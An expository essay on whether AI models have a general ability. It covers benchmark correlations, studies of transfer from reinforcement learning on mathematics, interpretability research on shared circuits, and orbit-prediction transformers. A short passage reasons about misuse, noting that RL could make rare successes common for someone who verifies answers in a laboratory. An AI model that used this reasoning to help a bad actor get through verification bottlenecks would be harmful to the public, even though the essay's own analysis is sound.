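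The amount of practice robots need for simple tasks is falling quickly. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The company claims an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, such as unzipping a pouch or twisting the lid off a jar. The rate rose to 83% after brief fine-tuning on five minutes of data per task. Generalist acknowledges that skills learned from one demonstration break down more easily than those learned through fine-tuning.

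These results are consistent with each other if broad training teaches a robot how to approach a task and reduces, but does not eliminate, the practice it needs for the precise part. The robot may learn a simple task tolerably well within minutes, but reliable or very precise work still takes an hour or more of practice on that particular task.

That practice requires someone to demonstrate the work, recognise when the robot has succeeded, and supply materials for what may be hundreds of attempts. People outside the company that built the robot's model can do all of this. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began a trial service that lets customers upload their own data and fine-tune its models for their own robots.

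## Training language models on mathematics and testing them elsewhere

A language model that does well on one benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, usually does well on others too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models ranked on many benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 between two benchmarks from the same category and nearly as high, 0.68, between two from different categories. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean correlations like these, and not simply the number of things someone can do. In people, however, such correlations (the g factor) can arise without a single shared ability, and with AI models there is a further reason for caution.

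### One factor from many scores

An invented table shows how researchers extract a single factor from scores.

| Model | Chemistry | Law | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2023) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B (2025) | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| C (2025) | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| D (2025) | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| E (2026) | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Each pair of the three tests has a correlation of 0.7. The usual method, principal component analysis, puts the tests on a common scale and finds the weighted total on which the models differ most. Because the correlations are equal, the tests get equal weights, and the factor is their average. It accounts for (1 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3, or 80%, of the variation in the table.

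But models A and E produce all of the positive correlation. Among B, C and D, which came out in the same year, each pair of tests has a correlation of −0.5, so a model that is better at chemistry tends to be worse at law. E may have beaten A on every test only because its developer had more computing power and data. The factor describes a real difference between the models, but we can't tell from it whether a shared skill or those extra resources caused the difference.

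Real data has the same problem. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which pushes the correlations up. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis and found one large component and a second that was only just larger than random data would produce. The second, named after Anthropic's Claude models, roughly corresponds to being good at long tasks with software tools but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. The *ADELE technical blog* cites other analyses with different numbers of factors, including a 2023 study that found one and another study that found three.

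The agreement between benchmarks is Epoch AI's reason for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale of general capability. The index does not come from the principal component analysis. Its method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), fits a separate statistical model directly to the benchmark scores, giving each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

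score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The index can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if no single benchmark suits both. But it gives each model only one capability number, so it can't be evidence that only one ability exists. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, because assumptions in the statistical model determine how large a ten-point difference is.

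An average score also hides whether a model fails only on trivial tasks or only on the hardest, as Dhar and colleagues point out. They would plot success against difficulty and call a model more general if its successes are less spread out along that curve. But if a model solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, doubling that limit makes the model less general by their formula. The formula is therefore a better measure of how predictable a model's failures are than of how widely its skills extend.

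### Learning from rewards and learning from examples

Experiments that change a model's training are more informative than correlations, and many of them use mathematics because a computer can check the answers.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. They used supervised fine-tuning to train one copy to imitate correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They trained another with RL, rewarding each correct final answer.

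| Test (score in %) | Before | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

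Huan and colleagues found that training with reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics alone raised scores on all 12 of their tests, while training by imitation lowered many of them. They also compared more than 20 existing open models and found that those trained with RL consistently transferred better.

The size of the effect is less certain. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative improvement on other tests by the average relative improvement in mathematics. For the RL copy, this ratio was about 80% on other kinds of reasoning. But a low starting score inflates relative improvement, and the planning test, where the model started at 10.7%, accounts for about 87% of the improvement outside mathematics in that calculation. If the model scored so low at first only because it didn't give its answers in the required form, much of this "transfer" has little to do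 with mathematics.

### Three studies that disagree

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open models before and after RL. Scores rose by an average of 2.87 points in the subjects the RL had covered and fell by an average of 3.19 points in others. These averages aren't very informative, because the models had little in common and the changes in the trained subjects alone ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 30.

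Hu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to imitate a reasoning model. They used RL to train one copy on mathematics, one on programming, and one on subjects that require a lot of factual knowledge, with 40,000 problems each, and tested all three on 16 benchmarks. Mathematics training raised mathematics scores by 3.13 points and lowered scores on the other benchmarks by an average of 1.81 points. Programming scores rose, but scores on questions about subjects such as law, finance and medicine fell.

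The copy trained on factual subjects did better at mathematics but worse on questions about those subjects, so its gain in mathematics is very unlikely to have come from skill at them. Hu and colleagues also repeated the mathematics training with a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and this time the other subjects improved by 1.41 points. The gap between mathematics and everything else was about five points in both models, which Hu and colleagues emphasise. However, the two models differed in whether mathematics training helped or harmed other skills, which is at least as important.

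In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on one domain at a time, with 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. Training on other domains considerably improved the models' performance in mathematics, programming and science, but their performance on logic, simulation and tables improved much only when they were trained on those domains directly. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest this is because the models saw much more mathematics, programming and science in pretraining.

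Training in other domains raised scores more on easy mathematics and programming tests than on hard ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the 7B model either on ordinary mathematics problems or on a selection of mostly harder ones. The harder selection raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on HumanEval, a test of short programs, from 82.3% to 73.1%. Training for the highest possible mathematics scores may therefore reduce transfer to other domains.

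Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, also used Qwen2.5-7B, in two versions. The base version had only gone through pretraining, while the "instruct" version had also learned to follow instructions. After RL on 10,000 mathematics problems from a collection called DeepScaleR, their scores were as follows:

| Model | Truth-tellers and liars | Zebra puzzles | HumanEval (programming) | MBPP (programming) |
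|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, before | 17.9% | 0.3% | 70.1% | 64.8% |
| Base, after mathematics | 26.7% | 21.5% | 82.0% | 39.2% |
| Instruct, before | 10.1% | 31.5% | 82.9% | 62.8% |
| Instruct, after mathematics | 25.0% | 29.7% | 78.1% | 53.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics helps with puzzles and often hurts programming. It did raise the base model's score on zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who owns what, but RL on programming problems raised it more, to 31.2%, about what the instruct version scored before any of this training. Training on mathematics barely changed the instruct version's score on these puzzles. The base model probably learned to read the question and present its answer properly, which almost any RL might have taught it.

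The puzzles about truth-tellers and liars are better evidence. The instruct version gained 14.9 points on them after training on mathematics and 7.4 after training on programming. If we treat the programming run as the control, about half of the gain from mathematics training was specific to mathematics, though the two runs used different amounts of data.

The harm to programming is also hard to interpret. The base model's score rose by 12 points on HumanEval and fell by 26 on MBPP, although both ask for short programs. If the model had become worse at programming, it should not have improved on HumanEval. Li and colleagues gave it three worked examples before each MBPP question and none on HumanEval, so it may have become worse at handling that kind of prompt. Training on Countdown, an arithmetic game, reduced the HumanEval score to 23.8%, but the instruct version lost only 3 points after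 the same training. Li and colleagues also found that scores fell severely when the prompt's layout differed between training and testing.

### Changing the choice of strategy

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, try to explain why the results conflict. They ran RL on Qwen3-14B-Base, which Huan and colleagues also started from, and on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model that could already follow instructions. Both models trained for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection, attempting 512 problems 16 times each at every step. The researchers then tested both models on 18 benchmarks, four of them in mathematics.

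| Test (score in %) | Qwen, before | Qwen, after RL | Gemma, before | Gemma, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Competition programming (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
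| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

On many tests outside mathematics, the same training raised one model's scores and lowered the other's. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Gemma had already had more training than Qwen and gained so little in mathematics that it had little improvement to carry over to other tests.

The Qwen results also weaken the evidence from the earlier study by Huan and colleagues. The same base model scored 10.7% on the planning test in their study and 54.3% in the newer one, so most of the 55-point improvement they reported may come from how they ran the test. RL lowered the instruction-following score by nearly 7 points in the newer study, whereas Huan and colleagues found a slight rise.

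Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose that a model solves a problem in two stages. It first picks a strategy, such as algebra or trying every case, and then carries it out. RL makes successful strategies more likely on the training problems, and this preference spreads to other problems that look similar to the model. With one training problem, the effect on a new problem is:

new probability of a strategy ∝ old probability × r^c

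Here r is the factor by which training changed the strategy's probability on the training problem, and c is the overlap between the two problems as the model represents them. The symbol ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 100%. When there are many training problems, their factors multiply.

Suppose that training raises a model's use of algebra on one problem from 50% to 90% and cuts its use of exhaustive search from 50% to 10%. On a new problem, the model chose algebra 40% of the time and search 60% before training. If the overlap is 0.5, it chooses algebra 67% of the time after training. Assuming the model always carries out its strategy correctly, its success rate on the new problem rises from 40% to 67% if only algebra works, and falls from 60% to 33% if only search works. Transfer is positive in the first case and negative in the second, although the model's skill at carrying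 out each strategy has not changed.

The same idea could explain why imitation often does more harm. RL rewards every strategy that reaches the right answer, and the model tends to keep favouring the ones it already favoured, whereas imitation favours only the strategies in the examples. Gemma's scores fell on all 14 tests outside mathematics after it imitated solutions by a Qwen model, while Qwen's fell on ten and rose on four.

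Some of these losses are probably not losses of ability, though. After imitation, Qwen scored 0% on one set of science questions, but its score on GPQA-Diamond, a harder set, rose from 42.4% to 56.1%, so it could still answer some science questions. The researchers allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer on the first set and 32,768 on the second, so a model that had learned to reason at length may have run out of tokens before finishing. RL had a related effect on the tool-use test. In one example, the trained Qwen model made the correct request for facts about axolotls, as it had before training, but then made up a reply and repeated the request, and the answer was marked wrong.

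### What the solutions show

To check whether strategies change, Cheng, Huang and colleagues collected 16 solutions to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after RL. They had another AI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, describe the strategy behind each solution and group similar ones, without labels showing which version had written them. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three approaches, while the trained model used only one of them, binary search.

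This fits the explanation, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear among the base model's 16 solutions to the same question. The theory assumes that RL only changes the probabilities of strategies the model already has. The unseen strategies could be new, or the base model could already have them but use them too rarely for them to show up. Sixteen solutions are too few to tell, because a strategy with a 5% chance of appearing in each solution has a 44% chance of being missed in all 16.

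The mathematics makes other strong assumptions. It treats the model's internal description of each problem as fixed, so training can't make the model represent two problems as similar if it didn't before. It also assumes a finite list of strategies that never grows. The theory therefore shows that changes in preference could produce the mixed results, not that they did. Cheng, Huang and colleagues did not put the explanation to the much harder test of using measured overlaps to predict in advance which scores would improve.

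### Old abilities and new ones

The theory is part of a wider dispute about whether RL teaches a model anything new or only brings out what it could already do. If it only brings out existing ability, a better chemistry score after mathematics training means the model has become more likely to use chemistry it already knew, not that mathematical skill has carried over to chemistry. The experiment in which random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the benefit of correct ones is some evidence for this second view.

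Researchers can look for hidden abilities in a base model by letting it try each problem many times. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.2%, that chance is 87% over 1,024 attempts. If RL had taught entirely new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails even after this many attempts.

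Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave the Qwen model 1,024 attempts at each question:

| Test | One attempt: before | One attempt: after RL | 1,024 attempts: before | 1,024 attempts: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| BoxNet (planning how to move boxes) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

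On MATH-500 and AIME 2024, RL made the model much more reliable without adding to the problems it could solve, which supports the view that RL mainly brought out existing ability. But the changes on AIME with 1,024 attempts are weak evidence. Each year's AIME has only 30 questions, and the change in each direction comes entirely from two of them. On three of those four questions, the more successful version of the model had only one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts, and an exact test gave p = 0.5 for each year.

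The results on BoxNet, a planning task, are harder to explain this way. After mathematics training, Qwen could solve 51 of 100 problems, up from 34, and Gemma could solve 30, up from 16. On one problem, which required moving a blue box to a neighbouring square before delivering it, Gemma failed all 1,024 times before training and succeeded 749 times afterwards. Its success rate before training could still have been as high as about 0.29%, so the training may have made a very rare plan common. But an ability that rare is not much use, so for most practical purposes the model had gained a new one. Without a comparison run that trained the models on something unrelated, we can't tell whether mathematics was responsible.

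Cheng, Hao and colleagues, who trained models on six domains, also found that whether RL lets a model solve new problems depends on the task. On AIME, their 7B base model overtook the trained version once both had 64 attempts, but the 32B base model never did. On zebra puzzles, models of both sizes solved problems after RL that the base models did not, though the training had included such puzzles. Sampling more randomly recovered some of the variety the trained models had lost, so RL had not completely removed the solutions they had become less likely to produce.

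The most useful evidence on transfer comes from combining these results with the six single-domain runs, which serve as controls for each other. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on quite different subjects, so much of the gain was probably not specific to what the training taught. Training on other subjects helped much less in domains where the models had seen little in pretraining and had more to learn. It seems that RL in one domain can bring out a wide range of abilities from pretraining, while the new skills it teaches mostly help only in that domain. BoxNet is the main exception in these studies.

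For misuse, how easily the user can check an attempt often matters more than where the model's ability came from. A person who wants a program to do something specific can let a model try a thousand times and run each version, so even a success rate of 0.2% could be enough. A person who has to test each answer in a laboratory needs a model that is right most of the time. RL on harmless problems could help this second person a great deal by making rare successes common, without giving the model any new skill.

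### From small models to frontier models

The models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. They are useful because outside researchers can train several copies that differ in only one respect, which they can't do with the most advanced commercial models. The experiments show that RL on mathematics can improve other skills, harm them or leave them unchanged, and that the result can depend on the starting model and the format of the test. But they don't show how much transfer to expect in a frontier model.

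One reason is that the results already change with model size. Cheng, Hao and colleagues' 32B model kept its advantage over the base model on AIME, while the 7B model lost it. Hu and colleagues found the opposite kind of trend, with larger models gaining more in the trained domain than outside it. The models were also much less capable than frontier models. Hu and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already answered every AIME 2025 question correctly, while the Qwen model got about a quarter right on one attempt after mathematics training.

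Longer training may also give different results. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training and used them to predict scores up to step 350. The predictions were good for mathematics but much less reliable for programming and planning. If transfer is hard to predict even when training is less than twice as long, short runs are a poor guide to runs thousands of times larger.

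Developers also rarely train frontier models in just one domain. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training on all six domains together worked about as well as training on each one separately, and sometimes better. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics raised Qwen's AIME 2024 score from 33.1% to 46.2%. After mixed training, it is hard to find a reasoning task that is really new to the model, or to tell which part of the training helped with it. A developer could test whether one domain, such as chemistry, helped by replacing it with an equal amount of something else in the RL for one copy of a large model. Outsiders lack the training data and computing power to run that comparison.

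## Looking inside networks for shared parts

Training several copies of a frontier model to test for transfer is expensive, but researchers can also look for shared skills inside a single finished model. If two tasks depend on the same skill, the network should use some of the same parts for both, and interfering with those parts should affect both tasks. Similar patterns of activity, like those that human and robot recordings produce inside the robot models, are not enough to show a shared skill.

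### Tracing an answer back through the network

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates these lists layer by layer. Its attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. After the last layer, the network turns the last token's list into a score for every possible next token. Researchers can read all these numbers, but the numbers mean little on their own, so researchers usually change some of them and see how the answer changes.

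Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used a method called path patching on GPT2-Medium, a small OpenAI language model from 2019. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is "Anna". The method works roughly like this:

1. Run the model on the sentence and on an altered version with a different answer, and record the activity of every attention head both times.
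2. Run the original sentence again, but give one head the activity it had on the altered version. If the right answer loses much of its lead over the other one, that head matters.
3. Do the same with earlier heads to find which of them influence the heads that matter, and continue back towards the start of the network.

In the sentence about Anna and Tom, some heads detect that "Tom" appears twice, others mark the repeated name as one to ignore, and "mover" heads copy the remaining name into the answer. In Merullo and colleagues' other task, the model reads a description of three coloured objects and is asked for the colour of one. Some heads detect that the object in the question also appears in the description, others pass on which object the question is about, and mover heads copy its colour.

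Of the 32 heads that mattered most for at least one of the tasks, 25 mattered for both, an overlap of 78%. Two random sets of similar size, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two. The percentage depends on the cutoff for counting a head as important, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

GPT2-Medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The heads that mark a name to ignore were also active in this task but marked all the colours, including the right one. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. They call these interventions "ideal", so the result shows what the rest of the network can do with the right signal, which the model may have been unable to produce itself. Still, a network can evidently contain a part that would help with a task and fail to use it properly.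 Similarly, the Qwen robot model could use what two robots had in common only when the data had the right format.

Different tasks don't always share parts, even within one small family of models. Merullo and colleagues note that the attention heads other researchers found for a number-comparison task in GPT2-Small have essentially nothing in common with those for the names task.

Two tasks can also share parts just because they produce their answers in the same way. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selects important attention heads using prompts written in symbols, then tests the same heads on prompts in ordinary language. The heads had some effect on those prompts too, which suggests partial reuse. But both versions asked for a yes-or-no answer, so the heads might have been handling the answer rather than the reasoning behind it. The same doubt applies to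 the mover heads in GPT2-Medium, since both tasks tested in that model end with copying a word from the text. It applies less to the heads that detect repeated words, which also overlapped a good deal.

### Sums in text that is not a sum

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its neurons each respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate them using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many represent something recognisable, such as Texas or a word that rhymes with "grab it". They traced how the features influence each other on a given prompt, then changed the matching activity in the original model to check those influences.

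Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The tracing suggested that the model first worked out "Texas" and then "Austin". When they replaced the activity for Texas with that for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the intermediate step.

The model adds 36 and 59 using two calculations at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

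The same last-digit feature was also active in text without written sums, such as a list of academic references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959 gives the year of publication, so the next item was 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore had the same function as in 36 + 59. It was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end. The observation started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the answer was minute 45.

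This is a clear case of a shared skill, since someone sorting training data by subject would probably not put journal references and astronomical tables under arithmetic. But the skill is very small, about one entry in an addition table. Before using it, the model has to recognise that a reference calls for addition and find the right two numbers, one of which isn't in the text. That earlier step is closer to what a scientist does with an unfamiliar problem, but Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model does it.

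The experiment also can't show how the model acquired the skill. It may have learned to add from written sums and then applied that skill to references, or learned from both at once. Only a training experiment could measure how much practice with one reduced the practice needed for the other.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes. The addition feature therefore shows that such sharing happens, but is little evidence of how common it is. They made one broader measurement, using paragraphs translated between English, French and Chinese. In the middle layers, a paragraph and its translation activated many of the same features, far more than two unrelated paragraphs did. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages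 with different writing systems. Larger models may therefore share more parts between languages, which fits the earlier finding that pretraining on text reduced the need for Python data more in larger models.

### Good predictions without the law behind them

A network can also do a task well without learning the principle that would make its skill useful on other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions, even in solar systems outside its training data.

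Newton's law says that the gravitational force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To find out whether the model had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues developed what they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way and not another when it has few examples. The probe tests this tendency as follows:

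1. Decide which facts determine what happens next according to the theory. For an orbit, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, known together as the state.
2. Make up many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. Vafa and colleagues made 100, each with 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Ask every copy for predictions about the same new orbits.
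5. Check whether orbits in similar states get similar predictions, and compare the results with those of a simple program that receives the state directly.

The model did badly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

The researchers also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, all nonsense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all. When the program used predictions from a simple method that received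 the true state, it found Newton's law every time.

The training did not require the model to know about forces. Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits before Newton explained why planets move that way, and a network can likewise continue a curve without modeling the forces behind it. Any shortcut that correctly predicts the next position gets a perfect training score, even if it is useless for everything else.

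Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in networks trained to play legal moves in the board game Othello, which they did almost perfectly. Different boards can allow the same set of legal moves, so a network can choose legal moves without knowing the whole board. When the researchers fine-tuned one of the networks to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one.

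But an incomplete picture of the board was still useful for other tasks. Vafa and colleagues compared a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves with an untrained one, after fine-tuning both on new questions:

| Question about the board | Accuracy without Othello pretraining | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more pieces? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more pieces in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
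| Does black have more pieces along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The pretrained transformer nevertheless did no better than the untrained one on the inductive bias probe. It was about as likely to give the same answer for identical boards, and less likely to give different answers for different boards. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe results generally transferred better, but this case shows that a network can do poorly on the probe and still benefit greatly from pretraining. For someone worried about misuse, accuracy on new tasks matters more than whether the network has learned how the game works.

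Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, without saying that the force values were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, although the models had surely read about Newton's law many times. The test covered only five solar systems and doesn't show how newer models would do, but it suggests that a model can be able to state a law and still not notice that unlabelled data obeys it.

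### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model failed partly because of how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones, so the network had to learn the layout of space from scratch. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly work out the force.

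Liu and colleagues gave their own transformer ordinary coordinates instead, and added small random errors to the earlier positions during training to make it less sensitive to its own prediction errors. They then checked which quantities they could calculate as a weighted sum of its internal activity. When the network was given 100 earlier positions, the sum matched the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The network given more positions worked more like Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and the one given two worked more like Newton, who calculated orbits from forces.

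The short view produces this result because of simple mechanics. For small time steps, the next position is roughly

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The network already has both positions, so to predict well it must work out the acceleration, which for a given planet is proportional to the force. When it sees a long history of positions, it can fit an ellipse instead, and this gave more accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues therefore had to withhold useful information to make the network use Newton's approach, and ordinary training for accuracy would not withhold it.

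Their result explains much of the original failure, but it doesn't show that the improved network could use force in a new task. They found the force in the network's activity but did not repeat the probe or fine-tune the network to predict forces. Their simulations were also simpler, because every planet orbited a star of the same mass. In the original data the stars' masses varied, and two positions are not enough to determine a star's mass.

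### One store of information for many uses

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looked for information that many parts of a model can use. In neuroscience, "global workspace" means a place where the brain makes a few pieces of information available to many otherwise separate processes. The Anthropic researchers mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

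They first measured how a small change in a layer's activity affects the activity after the last layer:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the list of numbers for one token at that layer, and h_final is the list after the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand varied prompts. Multiplying h by J and then applying the model's usual final step ranks the words that this activity tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts should pick out patterns that represent a concept in general and leave out those that lead to a word in only one sentence.

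The rankings often included words that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the model was asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, "spider" ranked highly in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another example, the model read a protein's raw sequence and the ranking included the protein's biological function, so information from specialised data can reach the same store.

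To test whether different processes use the same internal pattern, the researchers replaced the model's pattern for "France" with its pattern for "China" as it handled prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. The same replacement made the model give China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, replacements produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may do simple arithmetic elsewhere, or the method may not capture how it represents small numbers.

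Many tasks didn't depend on this store. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the store. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It must have had the same information in another form, which it used for writing but not for answering questions.

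The researchers also removed the ten most active patterns at every token across a range of layers. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy to near zero on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, but the model could still identify positive reviews and answer ordinary multiple-choice questions. It remained much better at school mathematics when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its internal activity. The store typically holds only about 25 of these patterns at once and accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

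### How large the shared parts are

The addition feature is a shared operation, while the workspace mostly holds shared information. Replacing France with China works only because the model had learned China's capital, language and continent, and it could have learned each of these separately. A shared store would let a model apply what it has learned about proteins to a question about toxins, but it couldn't supply facts about toxins that the model hasn't learned.

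The store does seem necessary for combining facts on many subjects, which makes it the most widely shared part in these studies. But as with the abilities people use for many tasks, that doesn't mean practice in one subject improves the others.

The largest shared procedure, found in GPT2-Medium, locates a repeated word and uses it to decide what to copy. This is a limited kind of search, through text the model has already read. Searching for a good experiment is much harder, because a scientist has to come up with possible experiments and predict their results. None of these studies found a part that does this in several sciences, or anything else that could reasonably be called a general ability to do science.

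That is only weak evidence against such an ability, because the methods work best on short prompts with one-word answers. A research project takes thousands of steps, and a model writes down much of its reasoning along the way. A habit such as checking results could carry over from research on enzymes to research on engines even if no single part of the network is responsible for it.

A more direct test would be to find the parts of a model that matter most when it plans an enzyme experiment, disable them, and have the model plan an engine test. Researchers could then compare the result with a plan made after disabling the same number of randomly chosen parts. If the engine plan was much worse in the first case, while the model's writing and factual knowledge stayed intact, both kinds of planning would probably depend on something more specific than general language ability.

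## Scientific discovery by specialist and general systems

Nobody has located a general scientific ability inside a neural network, but researchers can also examine the scientific work that AI systems produce to see which parts they do well. A discovery usually has five stages: choosing a question, forming hypotheses, designing tests that could tell them apart, carrying out the tests and judging the result. For example, a biologist who wants to know how a bacterium survives in hot water might guess that one unusually stable enzyme protects it. She plans to remove the gene for that enzyme and heat the altered bacteria alongside normal ones. If the altered bacteria die, she has to decide whether they died because they lacked the enzyme or because removing the gene had already weakened them, and she may need to design a better test to find out.

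If AI systems have a shared skill of discovery, a system that does these stages well in one science should do most of them well in another. Success at a single stage is weaker evidence of such a skill, because a specialist system can excel at one stage and be unable to attempt the others.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2 is probably the best-known specialist AI system in science. It predicts the shapes of proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold up. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, but working out one shape in the laboratory could take months or years. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 shapes determined in laboratories and on large collections of amino acid sequences from proteins of unknown shape. It uses a new protein's sequence and similar sequences from other organisms to predict the position of each atom, and it estimates how reliable each part of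 the prediction is. In a 2020 contest whose organisers kept the true shapes secret, most of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

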